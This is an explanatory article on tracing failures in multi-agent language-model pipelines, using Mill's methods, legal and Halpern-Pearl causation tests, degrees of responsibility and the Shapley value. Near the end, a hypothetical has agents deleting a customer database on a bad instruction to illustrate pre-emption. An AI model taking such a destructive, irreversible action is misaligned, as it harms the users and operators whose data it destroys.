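# Attributing failures in multi-agent AI systems with Mill's methods, plurality counts and the Shapley value

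## What does it mean to trace a joint failure to one component?

Failure attribution means finding which part of a system made it fail. Engineers have done this for ordinary software for decades. It has recently become its own research topic for multi-agent systems, in which several language models, each with its own role and tools, work on one job and pass their results to each other.

Two much older bodies of theory bear on the problem. John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843) gave rules, called canons, for finding the cause of an event by comparing cases where it happens with cases where it does not. Game theory has rules for measuring how much each member of a group contributes to the group's success or failure. Suzuki, Aleandri and Moretti (2025), in *Mill's canons meet social ranking*, proved that a strong form of one of Mill's canons and some further conditions together single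 out one such rule, a simple count known as plurality.

### One pipeline, eight runs

For example, a small pipeline might produce briefings on companies. A researcher R takes figures from source documents, a writer W turns them into prose, and a checker C compares the draft with the sources before it goes out. In one briefing, R copied a cost figure wrongly, W gave the wrong date for a merger, and C passed both mistakes. Either mistake alone would have made the briefing unacceptable.

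Suppose an engineer can run the job again with trusted substitutes for any combination of R, W and C, which gives eight possible runs, including the one with no substitutes. The substitutes for R and W make no mistakes, and the substitute for C corrects whatever mistakes reach it.

| Original components | Substituted components | What happens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | R, W, C | No error arises | pass |
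| {R} | W, C | The new checker corrects the figure | pass |
| {W} | R, C | The new checker corrects the date | pass |
| {C} | R, W | No error reaches C | pass |
| {R,W} | C | The new checker corrects both errors | pass |
| {C,R} | W | The wrong figure goes out | fail |
| {C,W} | R | The wrong date goes out | fail |
| {C,R,W} | none | Both errors go out | fail |

The run fails exactly when C is in its original version and at least one of R and W is too.

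A component is one model, agent or tool that an engineer can change as a unit. It need not be a separate agent. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, count the planning module inside a single agent as a component, and Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, include hardware and the people who work with the system among the possible sources of failure. The original version of a component is the component as it behaved in the failed run, and the reference version is the trusted or neutral substitute. A combination is the set of components that stay in their original version while substitutes replace all the others, so {C,R} means the original C and R with a substitute for W. A failing combination is one with which the run fails. Game theorists call any combination a coalition and would call a failing one a winning coalition. The failure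 table lists every combination and its outcome.

This table records only pass or fail, but failures can also differ in severity. If a briefing with two errors does more harm than a briefing with one, then {C,R,W} is the worst case, and {C,R} and {C,W} tie for second worst. Suzuki and colleagues work with such rankings and treat pass/fail as the special case with two ranks.

The choice of reference version can change whether a component counts as relevant to the failure. Suppose the substitute for C is another model that cannot open the source documents and so misses the same errors. Then {R}, {W} and {R,W} fail as well, and replacing C never changes the outcome. C now counts as irrelevant, although the original run is the same. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) reports on a pipeline of researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer with this limitation: the reviewer had no source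 documents and could check only whether the text was consistent with itself. Testing the design of that pipeline, rather than the reviewer's model, would mean giving the reviewer the documents instead of substituting a better model.

A failure table also leaves out what each component did. Suzuki and colleagues describe three firms that discharge chemicals into a river. Firm 1 and either of the others together raise the concentration enough to kill the fish, but firms 2 and 3 together do not. If C stands for firm 1, this case has the same table as the one above, even though firm 1 discharges chemicals into the river and C put no error into the briefing.

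### Four questions behind "who is responsible?"

Often the person asking wants to know which change would have prevented the failure. Replacing C would have prevented it, and so would replacing R and W together. Replacing only R would not, because W's wrong date would still go out, and replacing only W would leave R's wrong figure. The usual quick check is the leave-one-out test, or ablation, which replaces one component of the failed run to see whether the failure disappears. Here the test finds C but misses the pair of R and W.

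Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a benchmark on this sense of the question. A model reads the log of a failed run and proposes one new action at one step. The software then restores the run to that point, makes the change and lets the original agent continue. The score is the rise in the success rate compared with reruns in which the agent repeats its own action. They acknowledge that this measures where a failure can be repaired, which can differ from where it began. An agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40 can succeed after a correction at either step. None of the 13 models they tested could repair 5 of the 62 failures, which they link to runs that combine several independent mistakes. R and W are in that position as long as C is unchanged.

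Someone else may want to know where the first error arose. It arose in R, which worked before W. The failure table cannot show this because it doesn't record the order of events, and swapping the names R and W throughout gives the same eight rows. Finding the first error requires the log and a decision about which errors count. Published datasets use opposite conventions for this. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) labels the earliest step that introduces a decisive error which nobody repairs, and excludes later steps that merely pass the error on, so its label would fall on R. Chen and colleagues reason that the run can still succeed as long as a later component has the job of catching the error. They therefore attribute the failure to the step where that component misses it, which in this case would be C's. Both conventions are sensible, but a diagnostic tool tuned to one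 would get this case wrong under the other.

*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, marks three steps in each failed run instead of choosing one. In one example, the agent makes the decisive error at step 4, passes the point of no recovery at step 7 and produces the first visible sign of trouble at step 14.

Whether a mistake is "decisive" also depends on what we assume about the steps that follow it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Who&When dataset, calls a mistake decisive if correcting it would turn the failed run into a success. The steps before the correction stay fixed, while later steps are assumed to adjust and be correct. Under this definition, R's wrong figure is decisive because W and C are assumed to behave correctly once R is corrected. The failure table instead keeps W and C in their original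 versions, so the run still fails when only R is corrected.

How to divide the blame is a separate question. R and W are interchangeable in the table, so any rule that treats components alike and uses only the table must give them equal shares, even though R erred first. C's share is open. It could be all of the blame, since no run fails without C, or very little, since C made neither of the mistakes in the briefing.

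Responsibility for a joint failure may not have a fixed total to divide. In *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, Heitzig and Hiller (2020) imagine two people who shoot a third at the same moment. On some views, including the legal theory of complicity, each bears more than half the responsibility of a lone shooter. Then either the total exceeds 100 per cent or the pair's responsibility is not the sum of the two individual shares. An engineer splitting a week of repair work among components needs shares that sum to one, but a judge assigning responsibility may not.

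Last, the question can be who is morally or legally answerable. The candidates are the people and organisations that built the pipeline or chose to rely on its briefings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the different senses of "responsibility" with a story about a sea captain, which the encyclopedia article *Responsibility* recounts. The captain maintains that winter storms were responsible for the loss of his ship, but a court finds him criminally responsible for negligence, and he remains morally responsible for the deaths. Hart distinguished causal responsibility, which the storms can have, from liability, from the mental capacity to answer for one's acts, and from the responsibility that comes with a role such as captain. C has something close to a role responsibility, since its job is to catch errors, and the labelling rule of Chen and colleagues depends on that role.

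It is hard to get from a faulty component to the person answerable for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* treats influence over an event as a condition of blame for it, and notes that computer-related disasters seldom come from a single error. The Blog of the APA (2023) describes how hard it is to make a clear case for blaming the developers of an automated system, blaming the institution that deployed it, or splitting the blame between them by percentage. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap. The EU's AI Act at least requires evidence to be kept, since it mandates logging, traceability and human oversight for high-risk systems, as Dellibarda Varela and colleagues note. A log may show that C let the errors through. Whether the developer should have given C better tools, or the client should have read the briefing before acting on it,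 depends on their duties, which a failure table does not record.

### Why language-model agents make this harder

Ordinary software raises the same four questions. But Chen and colleagues observe that older methods of locating faults assume that components behave much the same way each time and that states can be traced exactly. Language-model agents reason and communicate in natural language, and their behavior varies from run to run. A row of the failure table may therefore need a failure rate instead of the "fail" used in the pipeline above.

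The logs are also long. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, collected 50 failed runs with a median log length of 286,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), compared with 2,400 in the part of Who&When they used. Tracing a failure is harder still when the root error occurs long before the run ends. In the LongRCA set of Zhang and colleagues, runs average 156 steps, and a median of 48 steps follow the error that the annotators marked as the root.

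An error also changes form as later components build on it. Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures in the output of their researcher component. In one illustration, a cost of $63.1 billion becomes $71.2 billion. The analyst computes a growth rate from it, the writer attributes the growth to supply-chain trouble, and the reviewer approves the result as sound. GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without the correct answers, flagged 72.0 per cent of the planted errors in the researcher's output and 50.9 per cent in the reviewer's. GPT-4o is an old model and all the errors were numbers in financial reports, so the decline matters more than the exact percentages. By the last stage, a reader sees questionable reasoning and naturally suspects the component that wrote it.

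Failed runs also tend to contain many mistakes. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had annotators review 50 failed runs and found 381 local errors, an average of 7.6 per run. One error in each run was critical. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 205, 104 persisted to the end, and 22 remained but had no later steps depending on them. Finding a mistake is therefore weak evidence of having found the cause. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) has a separate category for runs that fail without any one decisive mistake, and another for runs that succeed despite a flagged one.

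Experts who read the same log often disagree. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports how three experts judged 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, only 16.2 per cent were blamed by all three, and 56.1 per cent were blamed by only one. Some of this disagreement is probably oversight, but some comes from different ideas of what a correct run looks like. In one of the paper's examples, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. In the terms used above, the two have different reference versions in mind.

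### Five rules for reading a failure table

A failure table removes some of this vagueness, because the engineer must specify the components, their substitutes and what counts as a failure to build one. But each added component doubles the number of combinations, so ten components give 1,024. The engineer then needs a rule for using the table to attribute the failure to one component.

- Mill's method of agreement picks the component that all failing combinations have in common, if there is exactly one.
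- Mill's method of difference compares a failing run with a passing run that differs from it in one component, and picks that component.
- The plurality rule picks the components that belong to the most combinations in the class with the worst failure.
- Pivotal counts record how often, over all combinations, changing a component by itself changes the outcome, and the component with the highest count takes the blame.
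- The Shapley value gives each component its average effect over all the orders in which one could switch the components from reference to original, so that the shares sum to the total effect.

All five pick C in the pipeline above, provided the method of difference starts from the run that actually failed.

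## What do Mill's methods of agreement and difference say about a failed run?

Mill set out his methods in Book III of *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive* (1843). Mackie (1967), in *Mill's Methods of Induction*, traces the basic idea back through John Herschel to Francis Bacon's *Novum Organum* (1620). According to Liberty Fund's *Mill's System of Logic*, almost every later logic textbook that deals with induction includes Mill's methods, usually with some criticism.

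Mill writes of a "phenomenon" and the "circumstances" that accompany it, and looks for the circumstance that is the cause. In the briefing pipeline, the phenomenon is the failure, the circumstances are the original versions of R, W and C, and each "instance" is one row of the failure table. The five canons are:

1. Agreement. If several instances of the phenomenon share only one circumstance, then "the circumstance in which alone all the instances agree" is its cause or effect.
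2. Difference. Suppose an instance with the phenomenon and an instance without it have "every circumstance in common save one", which occurs only in the former. That circumstance is "the effect, or cause, or a necessary part of the cause".
3. Joint method of agreement and difference. Here the instances with the phenomenon share only one circumstance, and those without it have "nothing in common save the absence of that circumstance". The conclusion is the same as for difference.
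4. Residues. Subtract whatever earlier inquiries have explained, and "the residue of the phenomenon is the effect of the remaining antecedents".
5. Concomitant variations. Whatever "varies in any manner whenever another phenomenon varies in some particular manner" has some causal connection with it.

The components act before the briefing fails, so the engineer can ignore the possibility that one of them is the effect.

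### Agreement and difference on the eight runs

To apply the method of agreement, the engineer looks for the components that all the failing combinations share. The run with {C,R} failed with a substitute for W, which eliminates W. The run with {C,W} failed without the original R, which eliminates R and leaves C. The full run {C,R,W} eliminates nothing because it contains every original component. In set notation, {C,R} ∩ {C,W} ∩ {C,R,W} = {C}.

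This gives a single answer only if the intersection contains exactly one component. If W had made no mistake, only {C,R} and {C,R,W} would fail, and their intersection would be {C,R}. Mill allows for such cases by saying that the circumstances that remain "either are, or contain among them, the cause". The intersection is empty if the substitute checker cannot open the source documents, because {R} and {W} then both fail and have no component in common.

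To apply the method of difference, the engineer needs a failing combination and a passing one that differ in only one component, and the failing one must have the original version of that component. The table has five such pairs.

| Failing combination | Passing combination | Component that differs |
|---|---|---|
| {C,R,W} | {R,W} | C |
| {C,R} | {R} | C |
| {C,W} | {W} | C |
| {C,R} | {C} | R |
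| {C,W} | {C} | W |

Only the top pair includes the run that actually failed, so an engineer who starts from that run picks C, just as with agreement. Used this way, the method is the leave-one-out test. But the canon doesn't require starting from the full run, and an engineer who uses the two pairs that include {C} picks R and W. Mill's wording allows this, since the component need only be a necessary part of the cause.

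A complete failure table always contains at least one such pair, provided the full run fails and the run with only substitutes passes. If we start with all the substitutes and put the original components back one at a time, the first run passes and the last fails, so some step must turn a pass into a fail. The runs before and after that step differ in one component. The pair may not include the full run, though. If the failure had more than one sufficient cause, a leave-one-out test can find nothing even though the method of difference works elsewhere in the table.

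### The other three canons

The joint method applies the method of agreement twice, as van Heuveln (2000) shows from Mill's text in *A Preferred Treatment of Mill's Methods*, although many textbooks teach it as agreement followed by difference. One looks for what all the instances with the phenomenon include and for what all the instances without it lack. In one of his examples, two students with food poisoning both ate fries and beans, while two healthy students both avoided pasta and beans. Each comparison leaves two candidates, but only beans fit both.

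An engineer who had run only {C,R} and {C,W}, which fail, and {R} and {W}, which pass, could use the joint method to pick C. But {C} alone passes, so the joint method gives no answer on the full table. It could give one only if the failing combinations were exactly those that contain one particular component. Mill accepted that the method is this demanding, and held that a circumstance that meets its conditions must be "the only possible cause".

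Suzuki and colleagues formalize Mill's canons as axioms and argue that the joint method can apply only where the method of agreement already applies. This is true for a complete table, but for a partial one it depends on how one reads the canon, since agreement alone could not decide between fries and beans.

Mill introduced the method of concomitant variations for causes that nobody can remove. We cannot take all the heat out of a body, but we can add some and watch the body expand. A pipeline may also have a cause that cannot be removed, such as a language model on which every component runs. The method also suits failures that differ in degree. Suppose each error in a briefing adds one point of severity. Then {C,R,W} scores 2, {C,R} and {C,W} score 1, and the other five combinations score 0. Replacing C in the full run lowers the score from 2 to 0, and replacing R or W lowers it from 2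 to 1. A table of passes and fails would not show the improvement from replacing R or W, but the graded scores connect all three components with the failure. Mill warns that two things can vary together because of a common cause, so the engineer still has to keep everything else constant.

Mackie treats the method of residues as a version of the method of difference in which the investigator works out the passing case from known laws instead of observing it. An engineer who knows from earlier tests that the substitute for C corrects every mistake that reaches it can infer that {R,W} would pass, and can pick C without running that combination. With graded outcomes, the engineer can also subtract: if {C,R} is already known to score 1, W adds the other point in the full run. This holds for the full run, but it doesn't give W a fixed share of the harm in every setting. Mackie points out that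 such a conclusion requires the effects to be additive. In the pipeline they are not, because W's mistake adds nothing when a working substitute replaces C.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Mill often writes as if each effect had one cause. Mackie restates the methods in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions. A component is necessary for the failure if every failing combination contains it, and sufficient if every combination that contains it fails.

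A failing run shows that the components absent from it are not necessary for failure, and a passing run shows that the components present in it are not sufficient for failure. The method of agreement uses only failing runs, so it can rule out only candidates for a necessary condition. Mackie also describes a negative version that uses only passing runs and rules out candidates for a sufficient condition. The method of difference uses one failing run and one passing run, so it can rule out candidates of both kinds.

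The conclusion we can draw from eliminating factors depends on what form we assume the cause can take. Mackie works through eight such assumptions. The strictest is that a single listed factor is both necessary and sufficient. The loosest allows any condition built from the listed factors, including combinations, alternatives and absences. In a failure table, an original component is absent when a substitute has replaced it, so absences matter if the substitute introduces its own errors.

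The strictest assumption, that a single component is both necessary and sufficient for failure, produces a contradiction in the pipeline. {C,R,W} fails and {R,W} passes. R and W are both present in the passing run, so neither is sufficient, and only C is left. But {C,R} also fails, and {C} passes. W is absent from that failing run, so it is not necessary, and C is present in the passing run, so it is not sufficient. This leaves only R. According to Mackie, investigators discover through contradictions like this that they have assumed too much.

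Under the loosest assumption, both comparisons remain valid, but they show only that C and R are each a necessary part of some sufficient condition. In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), Mackie calls this an inus condition: an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. R is one because R and C together make the run fail, but neither does so alone. {C,R} is also unnecessary, since {C,W} makes the run fail too. The case for C is stronger than the case for R because C belongs to every sufficient condition in the table.

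With all eight runs, the engineer can state the full condition for failure. Mackie's procedure for n possible causes is to examine all 2ⁿ combinations and join the failing ones with "or". For the pipeline, this gives "C and R without W, or C and W without R, or all three", which simplifies to "C and (R or W)". More runs with the same components and substitutes could not add to this formula. The formula does not single out one component, so choosing one requires another rule.

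### When the inference is valid

Elimination works only if the true cause is among the listed circumstances and nothing unlisted changed between the runs. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive science* describes the list of possible causes as a revisable assumption. Suppose R copied the cost figure wrongly because the instructions shared by all the components were unclear about currencies, and the substitute for R happened to read them correctly. The failure table would look the same, and the instructions would not appear in it because they were identical in all eight runs. They would be part of what Mackie calls the field, the fixed background against which one looks for a cause.

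Unlisted circumstances that do change are more dangerous. If a provider updates the model behind R and W between the run with {C,R,W} and the later run with {R,W}, the later run may pass because of the update, and the engineer will blame C.

Substitution can also mislead. Mill noticed that an effect may come from "the means employed to produce the change" instead of the change itself. For example, a new checker might send the draft back to W, and W might correct the date on its second attempt without help from the checker. Mill's remedy was more experiments. One simple control is to replace C with an identical copy, after which the run should still fail.

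Lieberson's *Small N's and big conclusions* lists four assumptions behind applying agreement and difference to a handful of cases: outcomes are deterministic, measurements contain no errors, there is only one cause, and causes do not interact. The pipeline violates the last two, since R and W are alternative sources of failure and neither does harm without C. Mackie's looser versions of the methods can handle that, but they support weaker conclusions. Randomness is a bigger problem. Suppose a pipeline fails 60 per cent of the time whether its checker is the original or a substitute. If an engineer runs it once with each, there is a 24 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.4) that the run with the original fails and the run with the substitute passes, in which case the engineer will wrongly blame the checker.

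Even a correct answer may be crude. In Mackie's example, experiments can show that drinking wine causes intoxication, and later ones can show which ingredient does. Similarly, C combines a model, a set of instructions and perhaps some tools, and the eight runs cannot separate their effects.

### Plurality of causes and intermixture of effects

Mill devoted the tenth chapter of Book III to the main difficulties with his methods. One is plurality of causes, which is unrelated to the plurality rule. The same effect can have different causes on different occasions, as death does. This undermines the method of agreement, because the only circumstance that all the instances share may have had no influence on the effect in any of them.

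Suppose the only runs of the pipeline are those with {C,R} and {C,W}. Both fail and they share only C, so agreement picks C. But both would also fail if the substitute checker could not open the source documents, because R's mistake would spoil one run and W's mistake the other, whichever checker was in place. C would then be irrelevant. The two runs look the same whether or not C matters. A run with only {R} would settle the question, since it would pass if the substitute checker works and fail if it does not. Mill recommends this kind of step, leaving the suspected cause out of a combination that produced the effect. He criticizes people who just collect more cases of the same kind, and values one instance that eliminates a further circumstance more than "the greatest multitude of instances which are reckoned by their number alone".

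This difficulty goes away when the failure table is complete. Suppose an irrelevant component belonged to every failing combination. Replacing it in one of them wouldn't change the outcome, so the table would also contain a failing combination without it, which contradicts the assumption. The method of agreement therefore never picks an irrelevant component from a complete table. If the failure has several causes with no component in common, the intersection is empty. In the pipeline, C is a safe answer because all four combinations without it pass, but an engineer who has only a few failed runs to compare doesn't know that they do.

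Plurality of causes does not affect the method of difference. If {C,R,W} fails and {R,W} passes, C was at least a necessary part of the cause on this occasion, whatever causes other bad briefings. This is one reason Mill preferred difference to agreement. He also thought agreement by itself finds only what regularly comes before an effect, as night comes before day, without showing that one produces the other. He reserved agreement for suggesting what to test and for subjects where experiments are impossible.

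The method of difference also suits the question of why a run failed, which concerns a single event more than a general law. Mackie gives the example of the physicist Henri Becquerel, who was burned after carrying radium in his pocket. Becquerel attributed the burn to the radium because he could find no other relevant difference between the burned part of his body and the rest.

Mill's other difficulty, intermixture of effects, arises when causes act together. In what he calls the mechanical case, each cause keeps its own effect and the effects add up, like two forces on one body. In the chemical case, the causes produce something new, as hydrogen and oxygen produce water. Both cases occur in the pipeline. With the original C in place, the effects of R and W add up, each adding one point of severity. But {C} and {R} each score 0 while {C,R} scores 1, which is more than the sum of their separate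 effects.

Mill thought the chemical case was easier to investigate because a new effect is easy to notice. In the mechanical case, effects blend together and can even cancel, as when equal and opposite forces leave a body at rest. Mistakes can cancel out in the same way if R overstates a cost by 5 million dollars and W then understates it by the same amount. The briefing is then correct, but it would be wrong if only one of them had made its mistake. An engineer who sees only the final briefing has no reason to suspect either component, and correcting R alone will make the briefings worse.

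### Would Mill have used the methods on a team of agents?

Mill refused to use his methods on society, and in Book VI he explains why with the question of whether trade restrictions make a nation rich. The method of difference would need two nations that are alike in everything except their trade policy. But policies have causes of their own, so two nations that agreed in everything else "would agree also in that". The joint method might compare a rich nation that restricts trade with two poorer ones that do not, but the rich nation may combine advantages that the others have separately. The method of agreement is nearly useless here because prosperity has countless causes. Concomitant variations fail because whatever affects one part of society affects the others, and the method of residues requires already knowing the effects of all the other causes.

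Social scientists adopted the methods anyway. According to Kurzman's *The strange career of Millian methods in comparative social science* (2025), few of them had heard of the methods in 1970, but within a decade agreement and difference were standard tools for comparing countries. They continued to overlook the approach that Mill did recommend for social science, which he modelled on astronomy.

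Engineers can experiment on a team of language-model agents in a way that no one can on a nation, and this matters a great deal to Mill's argument. They can run two pipelines that have the same instructions, tools and documents but different checkers. The checkers differ because someone swapped them, so the difference has no hidden history, whereas a difference in tariffs between two nations would. Engineers can also log every message, while Mill doubted that anyone could record all the relevant facts about a society.

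Other features of failed runs make Mill's methods hard to apply. Qi and colleagues found that failed runs tend to contain many mistakes. Agents respond to each other's output, so a change in one soon changes what the others do. The same set-up can also produce different text each time, so two runs that differ in only one circumstance at the start may still drift apart for unrelated reasons, unless the engineer can replay the rest of the run. If the agents have been emailing customers or editing a live database, the engineer may be unable to restore the starting conditions.

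Mill's objections therefore matter little when an engineer can rerun the pipeline with substitutes, at least if the engineer repeats the runs often enough to deal with chance. They matter much more when the engineer has only a folder of failed runs from daily use. Those runs differ in their tasks and documents as well as their components, and an engineer who cannot rerun them is in much the same position as Mill's observer of nations.

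For subjects like that, Mill proposed what he called the deductive method, which is to establish how each cause behaves separately, calculate what they should do together, and check the result against experience. An engineer might find that R gets a key figure wrong in 10 per cent of briefings and that C misses 30 per cent of wrong figures. If C's misses are independent of everything else in the pipeline, about 3 per cent of briefings should go out with a wrong figure. If the real share is 8 per cent, the separate tests have left something out. Perhaps C misses more errors once W has put them into fluent prose. Mill was confident about such calculations for society because he believed that people in groups still obey the laws of individual human nature. Engineers have no comparable laws for language models, so they have to rely more on the check against experience.

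## What if the failure had more than one sufficient cause?

The leave-one-out test identifies C in the briefing pipeline because every failing combination contains C. Many failures have no such component. In 2008, three police marksmen in London shot a man who was aiming a gun at them, and the post-mortem found that each of his three wounds would have killed him on its own. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) uses this case to introduce overdetermination, in which an outcome has more than one sufficient cause, so removing any one of them doesn't change the outcome. The man would still have died if any one of the marksmen had held fire, so the leave-one-out test seems to imply that none of them killed him.

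### Either, both, and a majority vote

Suppose a pipeline of two components prepares price quotes. Component 1 looks up the price and component 2 adds the tax. In one run, component 1 finds last year's price and component 2 applies the wrong tax rate. This is the "either" case, because either mistake alone would make the quote wrong.

In the "both" case, component 1 proposes a payment to the wrong account, and component 2, which checks payments, approves it. The money goes to the wrong account only if both components are the original versions.

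For a slightly larger example, let three models answer a yes/no question and send out the majority's answer. All three are wrong.

| Case | Failing combinations | Leave-one-out finds | Agreement leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | {1}, {2}, {1,2} | nothing | nothing |
| Both | {1,2} | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Majority vote | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3}, {1,2,3} | nothing | nothing |

In the "either" case, an engineer who replaces only component 1 still gets a wrong quote because of component 2, and one who replaces only component 2 still gets a wrong quote because of component 1. An engineer who took these results at face value would conclude that neither component is faulty, although both are. The method of agreement doesn't help, because {1} and {2} have no component in common.

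In the "both" case the error goes the other way. Replacing component 1 prevents the whole failure, so its measured effect is 1, and the same is true of component 2. The effects add up to 2, twice the failure there was to explain, whereas in the "either" case they add up to 0. Leave-one-out effects are therefore unsafe as shares of a failure. (The Shapley value gives each component one half in both cases.)

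The "both" case seems to be common where one component checks or combines the work of others. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) planted faults in a team of language models that solves school mathematics problems. The team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier. They expected few joint failures, but they attributed 138 of 145 failures jointly to a solver and the aggregator, because the aggregator would have prevented the failure if it had carried out a stated duty. The figure depends on counting a neglected duty as a cause, but any analysis of a system with a checker has to decide whether to do so.

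In the vote, correcting one model leaves two wrong models, which still form a majority. Any two wrong models are enough to cause the failure, so no model is in every failing combination. Replacing components two at a time would work here, but ten components have 45 pairs, and if five models vote and all are wrong, correcting two still leaves a wrong majority of three. The engineer would also still need a way to describe a component that matters only in combination with certain others, a problem that arose in law long before it arose in engineering.

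### A necessary element of a sufficient set

The first repair is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition counts as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were all present and together were enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without it. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, credit the test to H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré (1959) and the legal scholar Richard Wright (1988).

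Unlike the leave-one-out test, this test lets the engineer set aside the other sufficient causes before removing the component. All the original components were present in the failed run, so any combination in the failure table can serve as the set. As long as putting an original component back never repairs a run, the engineer only has to find a failing combination that passes once a substitute replaces the component. In the "either" case, {1} fails and the run with only substitutes passes, so component 1 is a cause, and so is component 2 by the same argument. In the vote, {1,2} fails and {2} passes, so model 1 is a cause, and so are the other two.

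Braham and van Hees note that the test is closely related to Mackie's inus condition. Both are weak, excluding only irrelevant components. In the briefing pipeline, C, R and W all pass the test, and the result gives no indication that C mattered more.

### Causes that matter under a contingency

In *Causes and Explanations* (2005), the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl later gave a similar idea a mathematical form. They describe a situation as a list of variables, each with an equation that sets its value from the values of others. They argue that an outcome may not depend on its cause in the actual situation, but does depend on it under some contingency, meaning a suitable change to other variables. In the "either" case, one such contingency is replacing component 2 with a substitute. The quote is then wrong if component 1 is the original and right if component 1 is also replaced.

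Their definition of an actual cause has three conditions:

- The cause and the outcome both happened.
- Under some contingency, changing the cause would have prevented the outcome. Leaving the cause as it was must still produce the outcome under that contingency, even if one undoes some of the contingency's changes or resets other variables to their actual values.
- The cause contains nothing superfluous. A dropped match may be a cause of a fire, but a dropped match together with a sneeze is not.

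The clause about undoing changes was added because the 2001 version of the definition counted some events as causes when it shouldn't have. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes a counterexample. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots the prisoner with a different gun. The 2001 version made A's loading a cause of death, because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C had not. The added clause allows the change to B to be undone, so that B again does not shoot, while C still does not shoot. The prisoner then lives even though A loaded the gun, so A's loading no longer counts as a cause.

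Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation and Wright's legal test mostly agree in ordinary cases. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) gave conditions under which a definition based on Wright's test is equivalent to the Halpern-Pearl definition. All the examples Halpern and Pearl had considered meet those conditions.

### Degrees of responsibility

Both tests give only a yes or a no. Each of the 11 people who elect a candidate 11–0 is a cause of the victory, and so is each of the six who elect one 6–5, although a vote seems to matter more in the close election. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), measured the difference by the size of the contingency. A component is pivotal if changing it alone changes the outcome. Its degree of responsibility is

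1/(1+k),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make it pivotal. Anything that is not a cause gets 0. In the 6–5 election each winning vote is already pivotal, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. In the 11–0 election five other voters would have to switch before one vote decided the result, so each voter gets 1/6.

| Case | Other changes needed (k) | Degree for each component | Sum | Equal division |
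|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Three-model vote, all wrong | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/3 |

In the vote, correcting model 3 leaves models 1 and 2 as a majority of two, and each is then pivotal. Because one change was enough, each model gets 1/2, whereas dividing the failure equally would give it 1/3. The results differ because Chockler and Halpern's measure depends on how many votes must change before a model becomes pivotal, and does not divide a fixed total. If 2m+1 models vote and all are wrong, each gets 1/(m+1), and the sum approaches 2 as the number of models grows. Lagnado and colleagues compare a 3–0 vote with a 6–5 vote. Dividing a fixed amount of responsibility among the winners would give each more in the 3–0 vote (1/3 against 1/6), but Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each less (1/2 against 1).

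In the briefing pipeline, C gets 1 because it is pivotal in the full run. R and W each get 1/2 because each becomes pivotal once a substitute replaces the other. The measure ranks C first, which the NESS test could not do.

Chockler and Halpern also suggest using the degree of responsibility to check how well a system tolerates faults. If three models vote and all are right, each has a degree of 1/2 for the correct answer, and the vote would still be correct if any one of them made a mistake. If any component has a degree of 1 for a good result, the system has no protection against that component's failure. The redundancy that protects a vote from a single mistake can also hide faulty models from a leave-one-out test when most of the models are wrong.

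They distinguish blame from responsibility. Suppose ten marksmen fire and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman who fired the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thought every rifle was equally likely to hold it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10, the responsibility he should have expected to bear. In a pipeline, this way of calculating blame fits the people who chose the components better than the components themselves.

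A component's degree of responsibility depends on which changes the model allows. In an example from Halpern, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. If A could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing, B is not a cause under the 2005 definition, because its pollutant never makes a difference. If A could also have dumped 50, B is a cause, because its 60 would then have determined whether the fish died. Similarly, if an engineer can replace one component with a partly repaired version as well as a fully trusted one, the extra option can increase a neighbouring component's responsibility.

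Halpern's modification, in the same paper, avoids this by allowing hypothetical changes only to the suspected cause. Other variables may be held fixed, but only at their actual values. In the "both" case, each component is still a cause by itself. In the "either" case, neither is a cause by itself, but the two form a joint cause because the quote comes out right only if both change. When the model contains only the components and the outcome, the causes in this sense are the minimal sets of components whose replacement would have prevented the failure. These are {C} and {R,W} for the briefing pipeline, and the three pairs for the vote. An engineer can use this list directly to find a repair, but it doesn't quantify each component's responsibility.

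### When one cause gets there first

Suppose agent A deletes a customer database at 10:02. Agent B, following the same bad instruction, issues the same command at 10:05 and gets an error because the database no longer exists. If a trusted substitute had replaced only A, B would have deleted the data. The run therefore fails with {A}, {B} or {A,B} and passes only when both agents are replaced, which matches the table for the "either" case.

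A and B are interchangeable in this table, as R and W are in the briefing pipeline's, so plurality, the Shapley value and the tests above must all give the same result for both agents. But only A destroyed the data. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Halpern and Pearl illustrate it with Wright's example of two fires advancing on a house. If the first burns it down, most people would call that fire the cause, even though the second would certainly have done the same.

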